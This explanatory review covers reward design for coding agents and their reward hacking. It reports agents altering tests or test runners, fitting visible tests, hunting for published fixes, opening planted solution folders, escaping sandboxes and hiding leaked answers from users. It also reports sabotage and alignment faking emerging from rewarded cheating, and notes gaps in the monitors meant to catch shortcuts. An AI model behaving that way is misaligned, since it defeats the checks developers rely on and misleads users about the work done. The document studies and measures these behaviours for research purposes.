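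Runs in *CWM* can last up to 128 turns and 131,000 tokens. In runs this long, an agent may never submit its work, forget what it did earlier, or pick up bad habits that don't show up in the final test result.

In *SWE-Master* (Song, Huang and colleagues, 2026), about 20% of runs early in training used up their budget without submitting and scored zero. The researchers tested the files these agents had left and found that 24.3% resolved the issue, so roughly one in 20 of all runs contained a working fix but counted as a failure. Many of these agents had kept writing and changing tests because they were not confident enough to stop. The average reward fell, and training eventually collapsed.

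Song and colleagues responded by testing the final files of every run, whether or not the agent submitted them. A correct fix earns 1 if the agent submits it and 0.5 if the run hits a limit, so the agent gets some credit for the fix and more for finishing. DeepSWE, by contrast, leaves runs that hit a limit out of training. Song and colleagues do exclude runs in which the container fails to start, because the agent did not cause the failure. They also tell the agent after each turn how many turns remain. Reinforcement learning with all these changes raised a 32-billion-parameter model's score on SWE-bench Verified from 57.8% to 61.4%.

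Rewarding every token of a successful run can also reinforce nonsense. Meta found that some successful runs contained gibberish, especially on software issues, and that training could make it more common. Meta stopped this increase by rejecting any run containing a token that is both rare in the vocabulary and very improbable according to the model.

When a run becomes too long for Composer 2 to process at once, the model writes a summary and continues from there, several times if the task is hard. According to the *Composer 2 Technical Report*, Cursor applies the final reward to every token in the chain, including the summaries. If a summary leaves out where the bug is and the run then fails, training makes that summary less likely, so Cursor does not need a separate way to grade summaries. Cursor reports that this method consistently led to fewer errors than compressing the history with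 a separate prompt, and used far fewer tokens, but it gives no figures. The credit is still crude, because training also makes a poor summary more likely whenever the agent recovers and solves the task.

A developer can target particular turns instead. Ruan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon RL Needs Muon*, study a training method built around Muon, an algorithm for updating a model's parameters. The agent makes one attempt per issue and earns 1 if all the tests pass and 0 otherwise. Two penalties then lower the advantage of the tokens in the turn where a fault occurs:

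- up to 0.5 for a reply that is too long, with the full amount above 2,048 tokens
- 0.5 for a tool error, such as an invalid command

The length and error penalties together can lower a turn's advantage by at most 0.25. Either penalty at full size exceeds this cap, so a long reply that also causes an error loses no more than a turn with only one of these faults. The length penalty is also capped over the whole run and does not apply to the last turn, where the agent may need to explain its work.

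Ruan and colleagues ran ablations that removed the length penalty, the tool-error penalty or both. They plot the success rates but don't give exact numbers, and they draw no conclusion about what each penalty contributes. Their full method did better than the baseline with Muon alone, but it also changed the clipping and the advantage calculation, so the penalties may not explain the improvement. The models had only 2 and 4 billion parameters, and success was measured on the training tasks. There is therefore little evidence that the penalties produce a better agent.

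### Does partial credit beat a single final score?

The obvious way to give partial credit is to pay the share of tests that pass. JetBrains does this for its own coding tasks in Mellum 2. On repository tasks, however, most tests already pass before the agent does anything. Suppose an issue has one fail-to-pass test and 51 pass-to-pass tests, and three agents attempt it:

| Patch | All or nothing | Pass rate | Harmonic mean | CodeLift |
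|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changes nothing | 0 | 0.98 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Fixes the bug but breaks three other tests | 0 | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.5 |
| Fixes the bug and breaks nothing | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

When the reward is the test pass rate, a patch that does nothing scores higher than one that fixes the bug but breaks other tests. Xu and colleagues saw the effect of this in training. Among patches that changed the code, the average penalty for breaking tests was 3.71 times the average reward for progress. Patches that left the pass rate unchanged received 58.3% of the positive advantages. The model's score on SWE-bench Verified soon collapsed.

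One solution is to use the harmonic mean of two pass rates as the reward, 2fp / (f + p), where f is the pass rate on the fail-to-pass tests and p is the pass rate on the other tests. An agent that fixes nothing has f = 0, so its reward is 0.

Xu and colleagues' method, CodeLift, sets the weights from the test results of the model's patches. It groups tests that pass and fail on the same patches, so 100 tests of one function need not count 100 times. It also groups patches with identical test results. It then weights each group of tests in proportion to the share of patch groups that fail it, and scales the weights to add up to 1. In the example, 48 of the existing tests pass on every patch and get no weight. The three broken tests form one group and the fail-to-pass test forms another, with each group having a weight of one half. As the model improves, more tests pass on every patch and lose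 their weight, which shifts the reward towards what the model still gets wrong.

The other part of CodeLift assigns credit within a run. Agents usually test their work as they go, and the software saves a snapshot of the code each time. It later runs the hidden tests on these snapshots and divides the run wherever the results change. Each stretch gets an advantage equal to the score of the code at its end minus the average final score of the other attempts. Suppose that average is 0.5, and an agent reaches a perfect fix but then breaks three tests while tidying up, which lowers its score to 0.5. The work up to the fix gets an advantage of 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, and the tidying gets 0.5 − 0.5 = 0. If only the final score were used, the whole run would get 0.

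Xu and colleagues trained the same 30-billion-parameter Qwen model with each reward. The figures are the percentage of issues resolved in one attempt:

| Reward | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro, Python tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 26.0 | 12.2 |
| All or nothing | 34.6 | 16.5 |
| Harmonic mean | 34.5 | 16.9 |
| Harmonic mean with snapshots | 35.6 | 19.4 |
| CodeLift without snapshots | 35.8 | 19.9 |
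| CodeLift | 38.3 | 20.2 |

Stopping the reward from favouring inaction prevented the collapse but did not meaningfully beat the all-or-nothing reward. Better weights and credit within the run did beat it. Snapshots accounted for most of CodeLift's gain on Verified, while the weights accounted for nearly all of it on Pro. All the runs used the same random seed, so differences of about a point may be due to chance.

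CodeLift's advantage over the all-or-nothing reward was smaller with a stronger coding model and different training tasks. In that setting, the model trained with CodeLift resolved 1.0 to 1.7 percentage points more of the Pro issues. The method requires testing an average of 2.35 extra versions of the code per run, but no extra attempts by the model.

Xu and colleagues cite a study of competitive programming which found that rewarding the fraction of tests passed was not consistently better than all-or-nothing rewards, even with the tests weighted by difficulty. Partial credit can reinforce a slow brute-force program that passes the easy tests but cannot be developed into a full solution.

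### Step rewards and learned scorers

In their survey, Masud and colleagues recommend that developers reward individual steps only when they can reliably check the intermediate result. CodeLift's snapshots meet this condition because the hidden tests can run on unfinished code. Opening a file or searching for a function is harder to score, since its value depends on what the agent does next.

*SWE-MILE* (2026) describes two attempts to score such actions. SWE-Shepherd trains a model to rate them, using rough rules about which files the agent opens, what it edits and whether it repeats itself. It uses the ratings to choose actions while the agent is working, not as a training reward. G-RA rewards well-formed tool calls and good choices of tool during training, but only if the final reward is above a threshold, so an agent can't collect these rewards on a task it fails. Masud and colleagues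 similarly warn against weighted sums in which any secondary reward can make up for failed tests.

A learned scorer can also replace the tests, as in *SWE-World*, where a language model predicts the test results. When Song and colleagues compared its predictions with real test runs, the model had identified 71.4% of the correct patches. The paper's text reports 77.6% accuracy and 71.6% precision, but its table swaps these two figures. The table is probably right, because its figures imply that about 58% of the patches were correct, which is close to the success rates of the models that wrote them.

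On that reading, the scorer rejects about 29% of correct patches and accepts about 28% of wrong ones. If these errors were random, the difference in average reward between a better and a worse policy would shrink to 43% of its true size. The scorer still chose well among finished patches. Picking the patch it rated highest out of eight, with three predictions averaged for each, raised the success rate from 61.4% to 70.8%, compared with 76.2% for a perfect choice. However, Shum and colleagues found with other judges that choosing well among finished patches does not guarantee a good training reward.

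## How do coding agents pass the tests without solving the task?

Hidden tests check only the files an agent leaves behind, not how it produced them. An agent that copies the developers' published fix therefore earns the same reward as one that works out what is wrong. Agents can also alter the tests or the software that runs them, or write code that works only for the test cases they can see. Accidentally defective tests are a separate problem, because they produce wrong results for honest work too.

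### Which shortcuts go with success?

*The Verification Horizon* measures seven such behaviours in Qwen-Turbo, one of Alibaba's models, on its training tasks. An automated review covered each run's record, including commands, edits and web requests. The Qwen team had already deleted later changes from the projects' histories, since they could contain the fix, and had cut off network access for tasks that did not need it.

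| Behaviour | Share of runs | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| All runs | 100% | 59.99% |
| Retrieving the published fix | 4.32% | 72.34% |
| Searching outside sources for information about the fix | 7.03% | 61.69% |
| Searching the project's history for the fix | 21.11% | 56.55% |
| Shaping the patch around how it will be graded | 8.78% | 56.39% |
| Fitting the visible tests | 30.00% | 51.62% |
| Changing tests or their expected results | 3.69% | 47.29% |
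| Changing the software that runs the tests | 8.25% | 41.47% |

Runs that retrieved the fix were rare, but their pass rate was 12 points above the overall rate. Most of the other behaviours went with lower pass rates, which Qwen interprets as a sign that its precautions had made them less effective. Even so, fitting the visible tests appeared in about 26% of all passing runs, compared with 5% for retrieving the fix.

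A shortcut can help even when runs that use it have a low pass rate, because agents may use it mainly on hard tasks. Suppose half of the tasks are easy and agents pass them 80% of the time. On the hard half, honest attempts pass 20% of the time and attempts with a shortcut pass 40%. If agents take the shortcut in half of the hard runs, the overall pass rate is 55%. Runs with the shortcut are well below that, although the shortcut doubles the chance of success. GRPO compares attempts at the same task, so it would reinforce the shortcut.

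The labels also cover some fairly innocent work. In one of Qwen's examples of changing tests, the agent only added a new test file to reproduce the bug, despite instructions to leave the tests alone.

### Penalising shortcuts during training

Qwen then trained a different version of Qwen-Turbo with a monitor that checks each run against a list of suspicious patterns, such as opening the original pull request. When a run matches, a penalty on individual tokens lowers the reward for the shortcut. After each stretch of training, a reviewing agent inspects a sample of runs, prioritizing those that passed the tests or set off the monitor. If a new shortcut keeps recurring, Qwen adds it to the list.

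The table compares an unmonitored baseline with the monitored model. A flagged pass is a run that passed the tests and set off the monitor. The last column is the sum of the two before it:

| Benchmark | Flagged passes | Unflagged passes | All passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 41.35% → 0.70% | 36.49% → 64.98% | 77.8% → 65.7% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 23.76% → 0.84% | 50.73% → 66.33% | 74.5% → 67.2% |
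| SWE-bench Pro | 20.61% → 0.13% | 33.43% → 50.27% | 54.0% → 50.4% |
| Average | 28.57% → 0.56% | 40.22% → 60.53% | 68.8% → 61.1% |

Unflagged passes rose by 20 points, but the raw pass rate fell by almost 8, as one would expect if some flagged passes were on tasks the model could not solve by itself. A developer who looked only at the raw pass rate would have chosen the unmonitored model.

The increase in unflagged passes is also weaker evidence of better bug fixing than it looks. The monitor flagged 37.8% of the baseline's runs, and about 65% of the remaining runs passed. It flagged only 1.3% of the monitored model's runs, and about 61% of the rest passed. Unflagged runs therefore became much more common without becoming more successful. (The comparison may be unfair to the monitored model, because the baseline's unflagged runs were probably on easier tasks.)

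A more basic problem is that the monitor used in training also determines which passes count as clean. If the model learned a shortcut missing from the monitor's list, runs that used it would count as clean. Updating the list reduces this risk, but the reviewing agent sees only a sample and can also miss shortcuts.

An independent check would run both models on new tasks without access to the published fix, then compare their raw pass rates on unseen tests. If the monitored model still scored higher, it would be better at fixing bugs. If the two scored the same, the monitor would have changed how the model passes tests without making it a better programmer, which may still be worth having. Qwen cut off network access for evaluation in a separate experiment on building whole projects, but it does not report this comparison for the monitored model.

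Hidden tests can also reveal code that fits only the visible cases. *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (2026) describes two benchmarks that use them. EvilGenie also monitors the test files and inspects the code. SpecBench compares pass rates on visible and hidden tests across 30 systems-programming tasks. The visible tests check individual features, and the hidden tests check how those features work together. A much higher pass rate on the visible tests suggests that the agent wrote code to fit them.

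### Agents still search when there is nothing to find

*Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) cites a Cursor analysis in which one leading model found the known fix, instead of deriving it, in most of its successful runs. The model's score dropped substantially once Cursor blocked access to the web and the project's later history.

Agents still look for the fix when the environment is sealed. Gui ran nine models on 20 tasks from three large open-source projects, including the Linux kernel, with three runs per model on each task. The agents could read the code but not change it. They had no network access, and the copies of the projects contained no trace of the fix.

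Eight of the nine models still searched for the fix on at least some tasks. They usually began by trying to solve the task themselves and started searching when they got stuck, first in the project's history and then across the rest of the machine. One DeepSeek model reasoned that it was probably in a benchmark and that the fix might still be somewhere in the copy. A GLM model remembered that a fix existed and tried to download it, then worked out its own when the download failed. The exception, Claude Opus 4.8, triggered only one flag, on a task about a faulty build system, where Gui considers it normal to inspect the installed software.

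Searches were more common on tasks whose rewards varied more, and Gui uses this variation as a measure of difficulty. The sample is small, though, and cheating is hard to distinguish from ordinary engineering. Gui puts listing the machine's installed source code and libraries in the most serious category, but a programmer might do this for good reasons. He does not count a routine look through the project's whole history, even if it turns up later changes.

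Gui believes the models learned to search while training in environments that leaked the answer. This is plausible, since Qwen found that retrieving the fix correlated with a higher pass rate. But Gui did not train any models, so the experiment cannot distinguish this explanation from a general habit of gathering information when stuck.

### Planting shortcuts to measure them

Judging from a transcript whether an agent cheated takes time, and both people and language models make mistakes. Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, avoid most of this work by planting a shortcut and having software record whether the agent uses it. They began with text-based games, where the shortcuts included a hidden file with the answer and a bug in the game's code. Twelve models used a planted shortcut in 17% of runs on average, ranging from 8.5% to 28.5%. A model's behaviour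 with one kind of shortcut did not reliably predict its behaviour with another; GPT-5.4, for example, never opened the hidden answer but exploited the bug in 28% of runs.

Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, apply the method to 89 programming and command-line tasks. They put the reference solution and the grading tests in a folder that the agent can open, and software records any access to them. Each model attempted every task under five sets of instructions. The figures are the percentage of completed runs in which the agent accessed the planted files:

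| Model | No warning | Avoid unintended solutions | Avoid using a possible leak | Do not open solutions or tests | Do not read this folder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 22.7 | 11.8 | 2.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.7 | 17.4 | 2.3 | 1.1 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.5 | 15.9 | 5.7 | 0 | 0 |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.9 | 25.0 | 5.7 | 3.4 | 4.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.7 | 59.8 | 52.3 | 7.0 | 16.3 |

The second column is the most realistic, because developers can tell an agent not to cheat but can't name a loophole nobody has found yet. A general warning roughly halved the rate for four of the models. Gemini's rate rose by 12 points, but with about 87 runs per figure, that could be due to chance. More specific instructions worked better, though agents sometimes took them too literally. When told not to read the folder's contents, GLM-5.2 reasoned that it might still be allowed to run the files.

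Roth and colleagues call their figures a lower bound because the software detects only the planted shortcuts. But the figures may also include some behaviour that few people would call cheating, especially when there was no warning. A notice in the folder explains what the files are for but does not forbid opening them. An agent that looks around its working directory could open them without meaning to cheat, and the software records the access whether or not the agent uses what it finds. In one run, Claude Opus 5 read the tests, told the user so and offered to redo the work without them.

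The timing fits curiosity as a motive. When agents had only the general warning, half of the first accesses to the files came in the first quarter of the run, whereas Gui's agents usually searched after getting stuck. But agents accessed the files more often on harder tasks, so curiosity probably isn't the whole explanation.

### How often do models still special-case tests?

The published rates at which coding agents write code that fits only the tests range from almost zero to 100%, depending on the benchmark. ImpossibleBench changes the tests of programming tasks to contradict the instructions, so a solution that follows the instructions cannot pass. When Roth and colleagues ran it on the four models in the table other than Gemini, the models special-cased the tests in 78% to 100% of tasks. On EvilGenie, the same models each cheated in at most 2 of 100 samples.

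The likely reason is that ImpossibleBench leaves no honest way to pass. The benchmark measures what a model does when it must either fail the tests or ignore the instructions, whereas a capable model can often solve an ordinary task. Some of the special-casing may also come from treating the tests as a more precise description of what the user wants than the instructions. In either case, an agent would be more useful if it pointed out the contradiction between the two.

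Instructions not to cheat also reduce cheating. According to *Reward Hacking*, a summary of the system card for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, the model cheated on 37.5% of impossible coding problems, and on 20.0% when the prompt discouraged cheating. Both rates were lower than those of earlier Claude models.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model, reports that the model's rate of successful cheating in reinforcement learning environments is at or near the lowest of any recent model. The rate can be low because the model tries to cheat less often or because better environments block its attempts. The card also reports that the model sometimes uses answers leaked in its coding environment without telling the user. It does this about as often as earlier models did, but much less often than Opus 5.

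Anthropic's newer results show a steep fall in a related behaviour, escaping from a sandbox (an isolated environment meant to contain the agent). Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports on more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, where most tasks could be solved only by escaping. Mythos 5 used files or login details from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. However, Mythos 5.2 and its companion Fable 5.2 said more often than other recent Claude models that they suspected they were being tested, so the fall may be smaller in real use.

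### Does cheating on tests lead to other misbehaviour?

In Countdown-Code, cheating learned on one programming task spread to another. Khalifa and colleagues leave open whether reward hacking generalises beyond code. More worryingly, a model rewarded for cheating might become less trustworthy in general.

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic took a pretrained model, used synthetic documents or prompts to teach it about ways to cheat, and trained it on coding environments from the company's production training. The model learned to cheat. It also began to cooperate with malicious users, reason about harmful goals, fake agreement with its training and attempt sabotage when working as a coding agent. Safety training on ordinary chat prompts made it behave well in chats, but the misbehaviour continued in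 agent tasks.

Preventing the cheating, using more varied safety training, and inoculation prompting all worked. Inoculation prompting tells the model during training that cheating is acceptable in that setting. The model still learned to cheat, but it did not develop the wider misbehaviour. One possible explanation is that a model learns to disregard rules in general when it is rewarded for something it believes is forbidden, but not when it has permission.

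The researchers had taught the model how to cheat, so the experiment shows what can happen once a model learns to cheat, but not how often ordinary training has this result.

Permission to reward hack seems to work less well when the model learns it in advance than when the prompt states it. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) fine-tuned a model on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour. It then trained the model on 103 programming problems with incorrect tests and known loopholes, using a version without the loopholes as a control. The documents did not prevent wider misbehaviour once the model had learned to cheat. A belief learned from documents may have little influence on how the model interprets its own actions during training, whereas a statement in the prompt applies directly to the task.

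Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, asked whether teaching a model good values first would stop it from learning to cheat. They trained OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b on coding environments with loopholes. Its cheating rate on separate programming problems with contradictory tests rose from 3% to 38%. They then repeated the training with models that had first been trained to follow written principles, including a rule never to game an evaluation. That earlier training used documents about the principles, examples to imitate and rewards for following the principles.

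Models already trained to follow good principles still learned to cheat on code, and continuing to reward them for following the principles did not reduce the cheating. The earlier training had some lasting effect, since these models cheated less than the original model on short written tasks unlike the coding environments. But monitors caught a smaller share of their cheating on code, so the training may make the remaining cheating harder to detect.

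Cheating also spread in Anthropic's production training, though in a milder form. Some of the environments that trained Mythos 5.1 to operate a computer accidentally rewarded it for guessing login details. Anthropic found that related cheating then appeared in computer-use environments not used in the training. The tasks were similar, so this spread was much narrower than the change in the 2025 experiment. Anthropic checked every environment of this type and removed the faulty ones from later training runs.

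Removing faulty environments addresses the cause, but developers must first find the faults. Anthropic wrote in September 2026 that reducing reward hacking during reinforcement learning becomes harder as models advance.
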